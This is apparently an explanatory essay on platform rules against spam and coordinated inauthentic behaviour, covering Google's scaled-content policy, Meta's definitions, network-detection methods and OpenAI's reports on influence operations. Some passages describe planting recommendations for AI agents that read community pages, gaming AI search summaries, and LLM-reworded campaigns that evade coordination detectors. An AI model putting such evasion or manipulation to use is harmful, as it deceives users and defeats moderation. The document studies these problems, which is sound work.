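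Purpose is harder to apply. All four owners earn their money from advertising and want visitors from search. Each will probably title a page with the name of the trail because hikers search for it, but every competent website does the same, so this alone can't count as manipulation. Google has to infer motives. Some of the policy's examples are strong evidence of manipulation, such as spreading pages over several sites to hide how many there are. The paraphrased trail pages show no such sign. The best evidence against their owner is that the pages tell hikers nothing they couldn't already find, which makes search traffic the most likely reason for publishing them.

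In practice, a judgment about value often settles the judgment about purpose, and value depends on what else is online. Google tells its human raters to compare a page with "other pages on the web on the same topic". The model-written site based on official park data passes easily while nobody else has put the data into readable form. If ten competitors do the same next year, an eleventh site with the same information adds almost nothing, even if it is just as accurate. This is reasonable for a search engine, but it would be an odd basis for a fine, since an owner could come to deserve one because of what other people did.

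### Machine translation and public databases

Machine translation shows how much the rewritten spam rules changed. In 2010 Mueller warned that publishing text from a tool such as Google Translate could sometimes count as auto-generated content. In 2020 his colleague Gary Illyes said Google did not want machine-translated pages in its index, and illustrated the point on Twitter with a recipe that ended "Coconut milk will be children". Translation tools often made mistakes that bad, so using one was a reasonable sign of poor quality.

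The current policy no longer lists unreviewed machine translation as a separate example. It mentions translation only as one way to disguise scraped material, and only "where little value is provided to users". In June 2025, to match the March 2024 rule, Google also deleted its advice to website owners about blocking search engines from all automatically translated pages, according to its *Latest documentation updates*.

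Suppose the park authority describes its 5,000 trails in one language and has a model translate them into 20 others. That produces 100,000 pages that no person has read. They are clearly meant to help foreign hikers, and they do if the translations are accurate. Google's current rule allows these pages, but they would have matched an example of spam listed in the old one. A stranger who scraped the authority's pages, translated them and surrounded them with advertisements would still match a listed example. Yet the stranger's site could be the only useful one for hikers who read only Finnish. Its pages would have value for those hikers but a doubtful purpose, and the definition doesn't settle which should count for more.

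Pages built from databases raised a similar problem long before ChatGPT. In 2017 someone asked Illyes whether readable text generated from data counted as automatically generated content, and he replied that Google was thinking about it but had nothing to say. Search Engine Roundtable's *Machine Generated Content For Human Consumption Against Google's Guidelines?* noted that the definition seemed to include such text, although none of the examples addressed it. In its 2023 guidance, Google came close to answering the question when it approved of automated sports scores and weather forecasts.

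Under the present rule, whether a page counts as spam depends on what it adds to the database it draws on. A site with one page for each of 30,000 towns adds little if it repeats population figures that the statistics office already publishes in searchable form. If it instead calculated how long each town's residents take to reach a hospital, it might add a great deal, even though a program produced every page.

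| Site | Made mainly to rank? | Little value to users? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid writers paraphrase other hiking sites | Probably | Yes | Spam |
| A model paraphrases other hiking sites | Probably | Yes | Spam |
| A model turns unpublished park data into trail pages | Doubtful | No, while the pages are accurate and nobody else offers them | Allowed |
| A writer walks the trails | No | No | Allowed |
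| The park authority machine-translates its own pages | No | No, if the translations are accurate | Allowed |
| A site repeats official population tables, a page per town | Probably | Yes | Probably spam |

### When a rater cannot tell

Google pays people to grade sample pages. Their grades don't directly affect how any page ranks, but Google uses them to evaluate its ranking systems. The raters' instructions, which are public, therefore show in detail how Google wants its definitions read, though not how its software applies them.

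In the September 2025 edition of its rater guidelines, Google (2025) tells raters to grade pages "Lowest" if they come from sites built on scaled content with nothing original or useful. Under Section 4.6.5, a rater who does not know whether a model wrote the page should still choose "Lowest" if, after looking at several of the site's pages, they strongly suspect scaled content abuse. Under a rule based on how the text was produced, the same rater would have to guess the method or let the page pass.

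Section 4.6.6 applies to individual pages, whatever the size of the site. It requires a "Lowest" rating when nearly all of the main content is copied, paraphrased, AI-generated or reposted with little to no effort, originality and added value. All three must be lacking. The guidelines expressly state that the use of generative AI alone does not determine the rating, and that someone may put great effort into original artwork made with it. PPC Land (2026) could leave the impression that AI use is the offence, because it summarises a 2025 revision as an instruction to find AI-generated pages and potentially flag them as lowest quality. The guidelines also recognise that paraphrase can be valuable, as when an expert puts a government policy into plain language.

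Effort is still an awkward criterion for a technology-neutral rule, since it describes how a page was made rather than what readers get from it. The harm is limited because a page must also lack originality and value to be rated "Lowest". The site based on park data may have taken only an afternoon to build, but it avoids that rating because it offers something new. Google also counts effort of any type, including work on a page's functions, so a tool that let hikers filter trails by seasonal closure would count in the site's favor.

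To detect copying, raters paste a sentence into Google in quotation marks, compare the pages that come up, and use the Internet Archive to see which is older. The guidelines' example is a page about *The Wizard of Oz* whose text matches an old version of the Wikipedia article. Paraphrase is harder to spot. Raters look for text that contains only commonly known facts, overlaps heavily with reference sites, or includes a leftover phrase such as "As an AI language model", which is evidence that someone published a summary without reading it.

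In another example, the guidelines give the lowest grade to an article on the praying mantis that drifts into statements about "praying mollies" and "praying mollusks" and claims that poisonous snakes do not exist. They suggest that a program wrote the article and nobody edited it, but they base the grade on its errors, "no matter how this content was created".

Another example is a page about moving babies from breast milk to whole milk. The site claims to help parents make informed decisions, but according to its terms of use, AI may have partly written some articles, and these are meant only for "AI enthusiasts". Google treats the page as deceptive despite the disclaimer, because the disclaimer contradicts what the site tells parents on the page itself.

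### The predicted 40 percent cut

In *New ways we’re tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search*, Google announced the new policies and predicted they would reduce low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 40 percent. On April 26, 2024, after the changes had taken full effect, it reported a 45 percent reduction.

Google produced both figures using its own standard of quality, and outsiders cannot repeat the count because they have no list of the pages. Search Engine Journal's *Originality* quotes Google as basing the forecast on "our evaluations". The forecast covered the combined effect of the March update and Google's earlier efforts, and the March update changed the main ranking systems as well as the spam policies. The figures therefore do not separate out the effect of the rule on scaled content, or of making that rule technology-neutral.

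The later growth of AI-written text on the web does not refute the claim either. Google was trying to reduce worthless results, and a search page could contain fewer of them even if more of its text was written by AI.

### Spam aimed at AI answers

Google now often places an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above its links, and offers a fuller conversational search called AI Mode. On May 15, 2026, it clarified that its spam policies cover attempts to manipulate these answers. PPC Land describes a tactic that had exposed a gap in the policies a year earlier, in which a company published an article ranking itself the best in its field and Google's summary repeated the ranking as though it came from an independent source.

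Such a company needs only one article, so the rule on scaled content may not apply. The broader definition of spam as manipulation applies whether AI or the company's founder wrote the article. Enforcing it is difficult. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* describes research from Cornell Tech on AI agents that consult community pages. A stranger can comment on such a page to plant a recommendation that the page's author never made. The obvious defences all have drawbacks.

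Google enforces its policies partly through a machine-learning system called SpamBrain, which it refreshes in announced "spam updates". The one that began on March 24, 2026, took a record 19.5 hours and applied to every language. Google did not disclose what kind of spam it targeted. Another update followed in June, and Search Engine Roundtable (2026) reported a further one from August 18 to 21. *Google Search Spam Updates Use AI To Find AI Spam* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google said at an event in Europe that it was releasing more updates because there was so much more new content, and that it was using AI to catch spam. Even a rule that applies regardless of whether AI was used therefore takes more work to enforce when AI makes publishing easier.

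In October 2026 Google revised its spam guidance for companies whose tools let users publish pages, AI-generated output or small web apps. *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the new advice. Companies should keep pages out of search by default when users make them only to share by link, and watch for sudden jumps in new public pages and for "a small number of users generating a large share of indexable URLs". Although the guidance mentions generated content, a moderator can spot these publishing patterns without knowing whether a model wrote anything.

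### Withholding payment and deleting accounts

YouTube's nearest equivalent is its rule on inauthentic content, which it called "repetitious content" until July 2025. The rule covers mass-produced and repetitive videos, and creators can use AI without breaking it. YouTube refuses to share advertising revenue with creators who break the rule, but their videos can stay online. This penalty suits spam well because spammers want money. It helps viewers less, since the videos can still take up room in their feeds, and it won't deter someone who posts propaganda for reasons other than income.

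Google can also cut off a website's income, because it sells much of the web's advertising. Rijo explains that Google's publisher rules forbid it from serving ads on pages that violate the search spam policies. Since December 2024, Google has also rejected ads that lead to sites it removed from search after a human review. An owner found to have broken the spam rules can therefore lose search visitors, ad revenue and the ability to advertise through Google at the same time.

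Spotify goes further and deletes tracks. In 2025 it reported removing 75 million "spammy" ones, and it complained of tricks such as duplicate tracks, mass uploads and artificially short songs. A person could use any of these tricks with old recordings instead of AI-generated ones.

Reddit's moderators deal with spammers who want AI search tools to quote their posts. AI CERTs, a company that sells professional certifications, puts account deletions, apparently on Reddit, at close to 100,000 a day in 2026. Spotify's total works out to about 200,000 tracks a day. Neither number measures success, because a platform can delete more when it catches a larger share of spam, when spammers send more, or when it makes more mistakes. Judging the rules would require knowing how much spam remains and how many deletions were mistakes.

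### Vague rules and commercial power

Rules like Google's give the company that applies them a lot of discretion. An honest site owner cannot learn from the policy how many pages are too many or how much value is enough. When SpamBrain demotes a site, the owner receives no notice and has to guess the reason from a fall in traffic. Specialists have to guess too; after the October guidance appeared, the search consultant Marie Haynes asked publicly whether penalties for AI tools and app-building platforms would follow. If a ban on AI-generated pages defined the term well, owners would at least know what to avoid.

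Google's defence is that precise rules help spammers. If it set the threshold for abuse at 1,000 pages, spammers would build sites of 999, and its policy already mentions people who split their output over several sites. In *Why keeping spam out of Search is so important*, Google also argues that publishing its detection techniques would weaken them, and that the telltale signs of spam are in behaviour, since a poor page can contain all the right words.

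This is a good argument for keeping thresholds and detection signals secret, but a weaker one for hiding the verdict from site owners. Google already notifies owners when a human reviewer penalises their site, and lets them ask for reconsideration. Notifying them of automated demotions too would help spammers somewhat, because they could publish variations until the notices stopped. But spammers can already run much the same experiment by watching their traffic.

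A more serious worry is that a company with this much discretion can use it for its own commercial ends. The sharpest dispute concerns a related spam rule against what Google called site reputation abuse, in which a website publishes material from an outside supplier mainly to exploit the site's good standing in search. A medical site that rents a page to a casino promoter is a typical example. When Google introduced the rule in March 2024, it applied only if the host had little or no involvement in the material, but Google removed that limit in November 2024. The change threatened the income that some newspapers earn from coupon pages and shopping guides made with partners. Google competes with those newspapers for advertising.

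The European Commission began investigating the policy in November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, the European Union's law on the conduct of very large platforms. In August 2026 Google stopped penalising such pages in results shown to people searching from the European Economic Area, although it may rank them separately from the rest of the site. The penalties remain in other regions. The change in one region suggests that Google could do without the penalty, though the investigation does not prove that Google wrote the rule to hurt competitors, and readers of the medical site have good reason to resent the casino page.

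AI Overviews give Google another conflict of interest. Its policy treats stitching together other people's pages "without adding value" as abuse, and its own summaries draw on other people's pages. Google can argue that a summary saves the reader time, which is a real benefit. The owner of a site of summaries could argue the same, but Google decides whether to accept that argument.

A rule based on how pages are produced would reduce this discretion only if Google could reliably tell who had written a page, and Google abandoned its earlier rule partly because it often could not. Better procedures look more promising. In the European Economic Area, Google now promises site owners affected by its site reputation policy a quick answer to reconsideration requests and a fuller explanation of its reasons, and owners can take the dispute to an outside body. Google does this without publishing a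 page count or revealing how SpamBrain works.

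## Bots, fake accounts and coordinated inauthentic behaviour

A search engine can judge a spam page partly by what it offers the reader. That test is little help against covert political campaigns, because their posts often look like anyone else's. For example, an office in St Petersburg could run a Facebook page called Texans for Lower Taxes and fill it with the usual arguments for lower taxes, and every post would be acceptable if a Texan had written it.

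Facebook faced this problem after the 2016 US election. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm" (an office whose staff post under false names), had set up groups on causes such as Black Lives Matter. According to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* (2021), real supporters had filled the groups with sincere posts. A rule against the groups' content would have applied to the supporters as well as the agency.

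In 2018 Facebook began to call such operations "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", and that December its head of cybersecurity policy explained the term in a video (Gleicher, 2018). A month later the company removed two networks that originated in Russia. *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior from Russia* (Gleicher, 2019) stressed that Facebook was acting on the accounts' behaviour, "not the content they post". *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (Gleicher, October 2019) gave the fullest reasoning. It explained that most of what these campaigns share is not provably false, and that Facebook would accept it as political speech from authentic users. Facebook prohibits hiding the organisation behind a campaign, making the campaign look more popular or trustworthy than it is, or evading Facebook's enforcement.

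These campaigns are also hard to identify by their content. Facebook's investigators had seen operations copy real people's posts to build an audience, and had seen real people share memes without knowing that an operation had made them.

### What Meta's definition requires

Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy now starts with a broad offence, inauthentic behaviour. This requires a network of inauthentic accounts, pages or groups that the same person or people control in order to deceive Meta or its users or to evade enforcement. The deception must concern the identity or origin of an audience or of whoever the account claims to represent. For example, a page called Texans for Lower Taxes and a few fake accounts of Texans praising it would qualify if the same person ran them all to deceive users about who they represent.

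The offence becomes *coordinated* inauthentic behaviour when the operation is particularly sophisticated, relies centrally on false identities, and uses adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. It becomes foreign interference when the operators are in a different country from the audience they target, as those in the St Petersburg office are.

None of these elements depends on whether a person or a program writes the posts. A hundred employees typing by hand can break the policy, and so can one person with a language model. A museum that uses a model to write everything on a page under its own name does not break it. Meta adds that it applies the policy regardless of content or ideology.

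Earlier versions of Meta's policy covered coordinated campaigns only when their operators "primarily seek to manipulate public debate", and they also forbade deception about how popular a post was. Meta has removed the first passage, which widens the policy, and the second, which narrows it, although it can still act against fake engagement as spam. *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook?* (Rogers and Righetti, 2025) concludes that, because the definition has narrowed, some activity that Facebook once counted as coordinated inauthentic behaviour has stayed on the platform.

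Money rather than politics motivates many of these networks. Gleicher's *Inauthentic Behavior Report* described people around the world who used American political topics in 2020 to draw readers to sites full of advertisements or merchandise. They looked like political operatives but were closer to spammers. Facebook's penalties for such cases ranged from a warning to removal.

### Actors, behaviour and content

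*Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019) divides deceptive campaigns into three parts, the "ABC" of disinformation. Manipulative actors knowingly run covert campaigns. Deceptive behaviour covers the techniques that let a few people appear to be many. Harmful content is what the posts say or show.

A single campaign can raise concerns about its content, its behaviour and the actor behind it. In September 2014, apparently unconnected Twitter accounts spread news of toxic fumes from a chemical accident in Louisiana, with matching videos and a website. The content was harmful because the accident was a hoax, and the behaviour was deceptive because the accounts created the illusion of a spontaneous local panic. The platforms and the US government confirmed only years later that the Internet Research Agency was the actor.

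François places automation under behaviour, next to its manual equivalents. Bot armies, paid engagement and troll farms all serve the same purpose, so it matters little which an operator chooses. But deepfakes go under content. Generative AI therefore has no category of its own in the scheme. It can contribute to deceptive behaviour, for example by generating posts for fifty invented Texans, or produce deceptive content, such as a fake video of the governor. A rule triggered by AI use would cover both, as well as a party volunteer who asks a chatbot to correct a leaflet.

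### How investigators find a network

Accounts run by the same people tend to leave similar traces. Platforms are best placed to spot these because they can see whether accounts log in from the same device or internet address, or pay for advertisements with the same card. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) lists uniform posting rhythms, duplicated content and shared metadata among the signs platforms can look for. Facebook combines automated searches with investigations by specialists, which it admits are hard to scale.

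Outside researchers mostly have to work from public posts. *Setting the clock* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers choose an action, such as sharing the same link, using the same hashtag or publishing similar text. They connect accounts that did this within a set time of each other, then discard the weak connections. The resulting network can join accounts that have never interacted. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (Luceri, Salkar and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to TikTok, using signals that include synchronised posting, similar captions and reused footage.

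Suppose four accounts share links to local news on the day of a mayoral election.

| Link | Account A | Account B | Account C | Account D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 09:02 | 09:05 | 09:11 | 14:30 |
| Schools | 12:40 | 12:44 | 12:41 | Not shared |
| Policing | 17:15 | 17:21 | Not shared | 17:50 |
| Housing | 20:03 | 20:01 | 20:08 | 23:10 |

If a match means sharing the same link within ten minutes, accounts A and B match four times, A and C three times, and B and C three times. D matches nobody. A researcher who keeps only pairs with at least three matches gets a network of A, B and C. If the window were a day, D would match both A and B three times and join the network, though D may belong to a resident who simply reads the news later than the others.

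The evidence of coordination comes from repetition. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) quotes the reasoning behind an earlier detection method: many people share the same links, but they are unlikely to do so repeatedly and almost simultaneously without coordinating. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) applied this idea to accounts suspected of talking up cryptocurrencies so that insiders could sell at a profit. It sorted tweets into half-hour slots and kept only accounts with at least eight messages.

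A rough calculation shows why a minimum helps. Ten days with 16 waking hours each contain 320 half-hour slots. If two strangers each posted in ten of these, chosen at random, they would share about 0.3 slots on average (10 × 10 ÷ 320), so one shared slot would mean little. The chance of sharing eight or more would be less than one in a trillion.

Thousands of strangers will post within the same minute, without coordinating, when a team scores a goal. The cryptocurrency study reduced this problem by giving less weight to time slots in which many accounts posted, but its researchers read the tweets in the resulting network and found that many had nothing to do with cryptocurrencies.

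These methods detect coordination but not inauthenticity, and Meta's offence requires both. Accounts A, B and C might belong to three volunteers who receive the same alerts from a candidate's office. *Towards a New Typology for 'Coordinated Inauthentic Behaviour'* (Bruns, 2024) summarises a talk in which Richard Rogers pointed out that influence operations and large media organisations can leave the same pattern of activity. To tell them apart, an investigator has to find out who controls the accounts.

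### When a model rewrites every post

Language models make it easy to avoid one of the old signals of coordination, identical text posted by many accounts. An operator who used to paste the same message into 400 accounts can now ask a model for 400 versions of it. *PromptPasta* (2025), by Alethea, a company that investigates online manipulation, describes at least 400 X accounts doing something like this in support of figures and policies of the second Trump administration. Alethea found the network despite the subtly varied wording.

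In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) ran a more systematic test with data from Telegram, a messaging service where channels broadcast to subscribers. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels covering the conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran, then added campaigns written by a language model so they knew which messages a detector should find. Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting failed once a campaign reworded its messages, spread them out over time or left out the links.

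A detector that compared the meaning of messages did better. It found loud campaigns even when the model had translated the messages into another language, but it missed quiet ones. It also produced more false positives for some political perspectives than for others. That is a serious drawback in a tool for policing political speech, since members of a sincere movement also repeat each other. Fast forwarding is also weak evidence of coordination on Telegram, since channels in the real data made one in ten forwards within about two minutes of the original post.

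Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, found that AI-run personas can also produce the familiar signals of coordination by themselves. They simulated a social network of 50 AI agents and instructed ten of them to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. In one version, the ten knew only their goal. In another they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they met regularly to vote on strategy. With more organisation, the ten formed a denser network, reshared the same posts more closely and told more similar stories. Knowing who their teammates were had nearly as much effect as holding votes.

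The two studies are compatible because Antonakaki and Ioannidis varied their campaigns to defeat detectors, whereas Orlando and colleagues told their agents to win attention, not to hide. An operator who wants a hashtag to trend needs many accounts to use it at about the same time, which leaves a pattern however the posts are worded. An operator who spaces the posts out is harder to catch but probably less likely to make anything trend. Neither study measured how many real people such a campaign would persuade, so a quiet campaign could still be worth running.

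Researchers are looking for signals that are harder to disguise. Giglietto's overview in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior* mentions a 2025 proposal to use statistical patterns in how fast and how often accounts share links, which operators cannot manipulate as easily as the timing of individual posts.

The traces that only platforms can see do not depend on wording. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns of groups of AI agents that imitate human social life and work together. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* finds that the components of such swarms are emerging, but that nobody has yet shown fully autonomous ones to be in wide use. Even a swarm needs accounts, which a person or program must register and log in to. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who asked ChatGPT for code to automate their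 logins on several social networks. Their requests revealed their methods to OpenAI, whereas older troll farms had no AI provider that could observe them.

Detecting AI-written text would be a poor replacement for the signals that have weakened. Antonakaki and Ioannidis note that these detectors judge messages one at a time and have limited reliability on short posts in several languages. Even a perfect detector would show only that a model wrote a post, and many honest people use models to write their posts.

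### Teenagers, volunteers and an extremist movement

In June 2020 thousands of seats were empty at Donald Trump's campaign rally in Tulsa, Oklahoma. Young TikTok users and fans of Korean pop music had reserved tickets they did not intend to use, after a grandmother in Iowa suggested it in a video. They posted videos of their own, deleted them after a day or two to hide the plan, and shared tips on how to get a phone number so they could sign up with false details. The prank inflated the campaign's expectations, though The Christian Science Monitor's *How teens used TikTok to troll Donald Trump's Tulsa rally* cautions that it may not explain the low turnout.

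This was certainly coordinated, and in an everyday sense it was inauthentic. The legal scholar evelyn douek asked on Twitter how it differed from the campaigns that platforms removed, and described the episode in the Slate article *What is coordinated inauthentic behavior on social media?* (2020). Facebook's head of security replied that the stunt did not meet the company's definition because it involved no fake accounts and did not mislead users of the platform itself. It misled Trump's campaign staff instead. A rule about behaviour has to apply equally if conspiracy theorists do the same to a Democratic rally, and douek insists there can be no exemption for pranks in a good cause.

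Campaign volunteers who post from a script are an easier case, because they use their own names and coordinate openly enough. The researcher Shannon McGregor, quoted in the Columbia Journalism Review, calls this "a routine campaign practice". The case is harder when a campaign pays people to post and they hide the payment. In 2020 a marketing firm working for the conservative organisation Turning Point USA recruited teenagers to pose as unaffiliated voters. CNetS's *Evidence of a coordinated network amplifying inauthentic narratives* (2020) describes them posting identical messages, including false claims about Covid-19 and electoral fraud, until Facebook and Twitter suspended some of the accounts. A ban on bots or AI-generated text would not have applied to either group, because people wrote and posted the messages.

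By contrast, the harm done by the German Querdenken ("lateral thinking") movement did not depend on false identities. The movement opposed Covid-19 restrictions, and some of its members had attacked journalists and police. Gleicher (2021) said in *Removing New Types of Harmful Networks* that its organisers had used authentic and duplicate accounts to spread health misinformation, hate speech and incitement to violence. Facebook had repeatedly removed individual posts. On September 16, 2021, it also removed the movement's core network under a new policy against "coordinated social harm", which covers tightly organised groups of mostly authentic users who systematically break other rules together.

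Facebook removed fewer than 150 accounts, pages and groups. According to The Herald (2021), researchers at Reset, a British non-profit monitoring the Querdenken movement, found that many similar posts remained online. Many of the removed comments had come from people arguing against Querdenken. The timing, days before a German federal election, also drew criticism. Verfassungsblog's *Facebook suspends accounts of German Covid-19-deniers* (2021) objected that the removal had no legal basis apart from Facebook's own standards.

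Deleting a whole network removes harmless comments along with harmful ones. This is easier to defend when all the accounts are fictitious, because it silences no real person. The social harm policy lacks this advantage because it is meant to cover people who are open about who they are. Like the older policy, it applies regardless of how anyone produces the posts.

### Matters of degree

According to douek, the concept of coordinated inauthentic behaviour creates hard cases because coordination and authenticity are matters of degree. Someone has to decide how many accounts make a network, and whether a false location or a hidden payment makes an account fake. Platforms present these decisions as technical findings about behaviour, but they involve value judgments that all sorts of political actors will exploit. In early 2020, for example, Michael Bloomberg's presidential campaign had employees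 tweet identical messages and paid popular accounts to post memes, and the platforms struggled to decide how to respond.

Facebook answers that the use of fake accounts is a clear dividing line. It said this about Tulsa, and again about 14 large pages that presented themselves as independent but published the same articles from the Daily Wire, a conservative site, at the same time and with the same text. Real accounts ran the pages, so Facebook did not count this as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, though it later conceded that the pages had broken its rules on branded content.

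The line doesn't depend on a user's politics, because whether a person called Mary from Houston exists is a question of fact. It also separates volunteers with a script from a troll farm, which posting patterns often can't do. But it excludes much deception by people with genuine accounts, such as the owners of those 14 pages. A leaked 2021 internal Facebook report on the movement that disputed the 2020 election result concluded that the company's emphasis on fake accounts had kept it from acting against real people before the attack on the US Capitol.

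Outsiders also find it hard to check where the line falls. François points out that platforms can see far more evidence about actors and behaviour than researchers or regulators can, whereas anybody can read a post. The public can therefore argue about a company's decision to remove a network for what it said, but mostly has to trust the company when the decision rests on login records. Better disclosure would help. While accepting that it might make evasion easier, douek doubts that platforms have struck the right balance.

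*The discursive function of Meta's Newsroom* (Hurcombe and colleagues, 2025) argues that vague terms such as "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" were useful to Meta because they could fit whatever problems the company could plausibly tackle with technology. The paper analyses 181 of Meta's announcements from January 2016 to February 2021. In them, Meta blamed outside deceivers it was already catching, and paid little attention to fiercely partisan accounts with large followings or to the part Facebook Groups played in spreading false claims about vaccines and elections. The term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" has since spread into the European Union's 2022 code of practice on disinformation and an Australian industry code.

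An analysis of press announcements can show what a company emphasised, but not why it chose a particular rule. Facebook also had the legitimate reasons that Gleicher gave. Whatever the motive, the term's spread into regulation is a concern, because the best-known definition is Facebook's and the company has rewritten it several times.

Replacing the concept of coordinated inauthentic behaviour with a rule about AI would not make it easier to draw a line, because AI use is also a matter of degree. Enforcement would depend on who wrote each sentence instead of who is behind an account. Both are hard to establish, but users can tell whether somebody is deceiving them only if they know who is behind the account.

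The harm from this deception is uncertain. Appel and colleagues, cited in Giglietto's overview, studied networks that Meta identified as deceptive during the 2020 US election. The networks reached 37 million American Facebook users, but three of them accounted for about 80 percent of that reach. Most of the networks' reach came from ordinary accounts that reshared their posts. An apparent effect on people's ability to tell true from false news disappeared once the researchers accounted for differences that existed before exposure.

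### Declared and undeclared bots

Bots can be a nuisance even without a false identity, and some are useful, so many platforms have separate rules for them. These platforms usually allow bots that are identified as bots and act against those that aren't. X lets an automated account carry a label naming the human-run account responsible for it, and it suspends accounts that break its authenticity policy, as DiResta notes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*. The chat service Discord gives bots their own type of account with a visible tag, and forbids users from automating ordinary accounts.

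The English Wikipedia is stricter and requires anyone who wants to run a bot to describe its task and get approval first. The bot normally edits from a separate account whose name or page identifies it as a bot. An unapproved bot may be blocked even if its edits are correct, because a program with a small mistake can damage thousands of articles before anybody notices. But the policy treats fast, careless, large-scale editing as equally disruptive when a person does it by hand.

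All these rules are production-based, because automation triggers them. X and Discord, however, mainly require bots to disclose that they are automated. A bot that does so can post freely as long as it follows the other rules, such as the one against harassment. California's bot law also lets operators avoid liability by disclosing the bot. Fisher and colleagues exempt bots from their general argument, but they similarly accept that a platform may welcome bots that identify themselves.

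Rules on bots and rules on false identity catch different accounts. An employee who poses online as Mary from Houston breaks only the rule on false identity. An unlabelled program that posts river levels under the name River Levels isn't posing as anyone, so it would break only a rule requiring bots to declare themselves. A program that poses as Mary breaks both. The bot rule then gives the platform a second ground for removal, which is particularly useful when it can prove automation but cannot discover who is behind the account.

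It can be hard to tell from automation alone what someone intends. Giglietto's overview describes research by Graham finding that people often use bots as part of a shared online culture, not to manipulate anyone. A rule requiring such people to disclose their bots suits them better than a ban, because they can comply and keep using them.

### The false fronts of October 2026

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind two covert operations, one Russian and one Iranian. Both used AI alongside a great deal of human work.

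The Russian operation ran a self-described research platform in Latin America called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora and the region's relations with India. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators apparently controlled it through an invented person, Mia Clark. The center recruited local staff who, as far as OpenAI could tell, did not know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that much of what the center published was original research by these employees and not AI-generated.

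The operators mainly used ChatGPT for office work. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that they used it to update their bosses. They also used it to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. Some of the claims in this material spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

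The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and offered their articles to publications that covered international affairs. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles published or republished under these names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. ChatGPT improved the articles and helped write the pitches to editors. It also generated batches of comments in English and Persian for social media. The comments were the most automated part of the operation and among the least successful, attracting few likes or replies. The articles were published because human editors accepted them.

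OpenAI said that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". About six weeks earlier, its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) had described a similar method, in which accounts promoted a so-called expert community based in Israel. The company has an interest in presenting AI as a minor part of these campaigns, and it can observe only operators who use its own models. An operation that used a downloadable model to run thousands of personas would not appear in its records.

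A rule based on how content was produced would have added little against the two operations OpenAI did observe. A ban on AI-generated content would not have covered the center's research, since people wrote much of it, or the internal reports, which nobody published. It might have covered the Iranian articles, depending on how much ChatGPT had changed them. A rule broad enough to cover articles that a model had only improved would also cover the work of honest journalists who use a model to polish their writing in a second language. The false names were reason enough for an editor to reject the articles, whoever wrote them.

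The forged documents are the strongest argument for a rule about AI. If generators had to mark their output and the mark survived, a fact-checker might expose a supposed leak within minutes instead of days. Operators could avoid the mark by retyping the text or using a generator that doesn't add one. But some operators are careless, as these were when they wrote reports to their superiors on an American company's servers.

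## Whether cheap volume makes a different problem

Google's spam policy and Meta's rules on false identities both depend on somebody finding the abuse, which is feasible only while there isn't too much of it. Critics of technology-neutral rules can object that the effort of producing content used to keep the amount manageable. A magazine could invite stories from anyone, and a funder could accept any number of proposals, because each one took its author days or weeks to write. AI removes most of that effort, but a reader still takes as long as before to recognize a worthless submission. A sound rule may therefore fail because too many people break it.

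arXiv has described the same change in its own work. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, recalls a "practical limit" on how fast anyone could produce independent papers. Volunteer moderators only had to restrain the few people who went well above it. With AI tools, nobody knows where that limit now lies.

Defenders of neutral rules can reply that the problem is bigger but not new. A former system administrator, posting in *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, compares AI posts on forums to the e-mail spam of the late 1990s and early 2000s, which made e-mail almost useless at one small firm. Even then, sending a million copies of an advertisement cost almost nothing. But copies are easy to filter, and spammers can now have a model reword every message, as the operators of some covert campaigns do.

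Both sides have a point. The problem with a worthless submission is that it wastes a reader's time, whether a person or an AI wrote it. But because of AI, institutions need more enforcement to deter people from sending them.

### What a one-cent article does to moderation

Suppose, using invented figures, that a junk article earns its sender $0.50 if it survives moderation and nothing if moderators remove it. A sender who spends $10 of labour on each article loses at least $9.50 every time, even if moderators remove nothing, so the site hardly needs a rule to deter them.

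Now suppose a model writes the article for one cent. The sender's expected profit per article is $0.50 times the share that survives, minus $0.01. That is positive as long as more than 2 percent survive (0.01 ÷ 0.50). For a batch of 100,000 articles, which costs $1,000 to make, the results are:

| Share that survives | Income | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5,000 | $4,000 |
| 5% | $2,500 | $1,500 |
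| 2% | $1,000 | $0 |
| 1% | $500 | −$500 |

If moderators remove 95 percent of the junk, the sender still makes $1,500 and has reason to send another batch. If the cost of an article fell to a tenth of a cent, moderators would have to remove more than 99.8 percent to make the business unprofitable.

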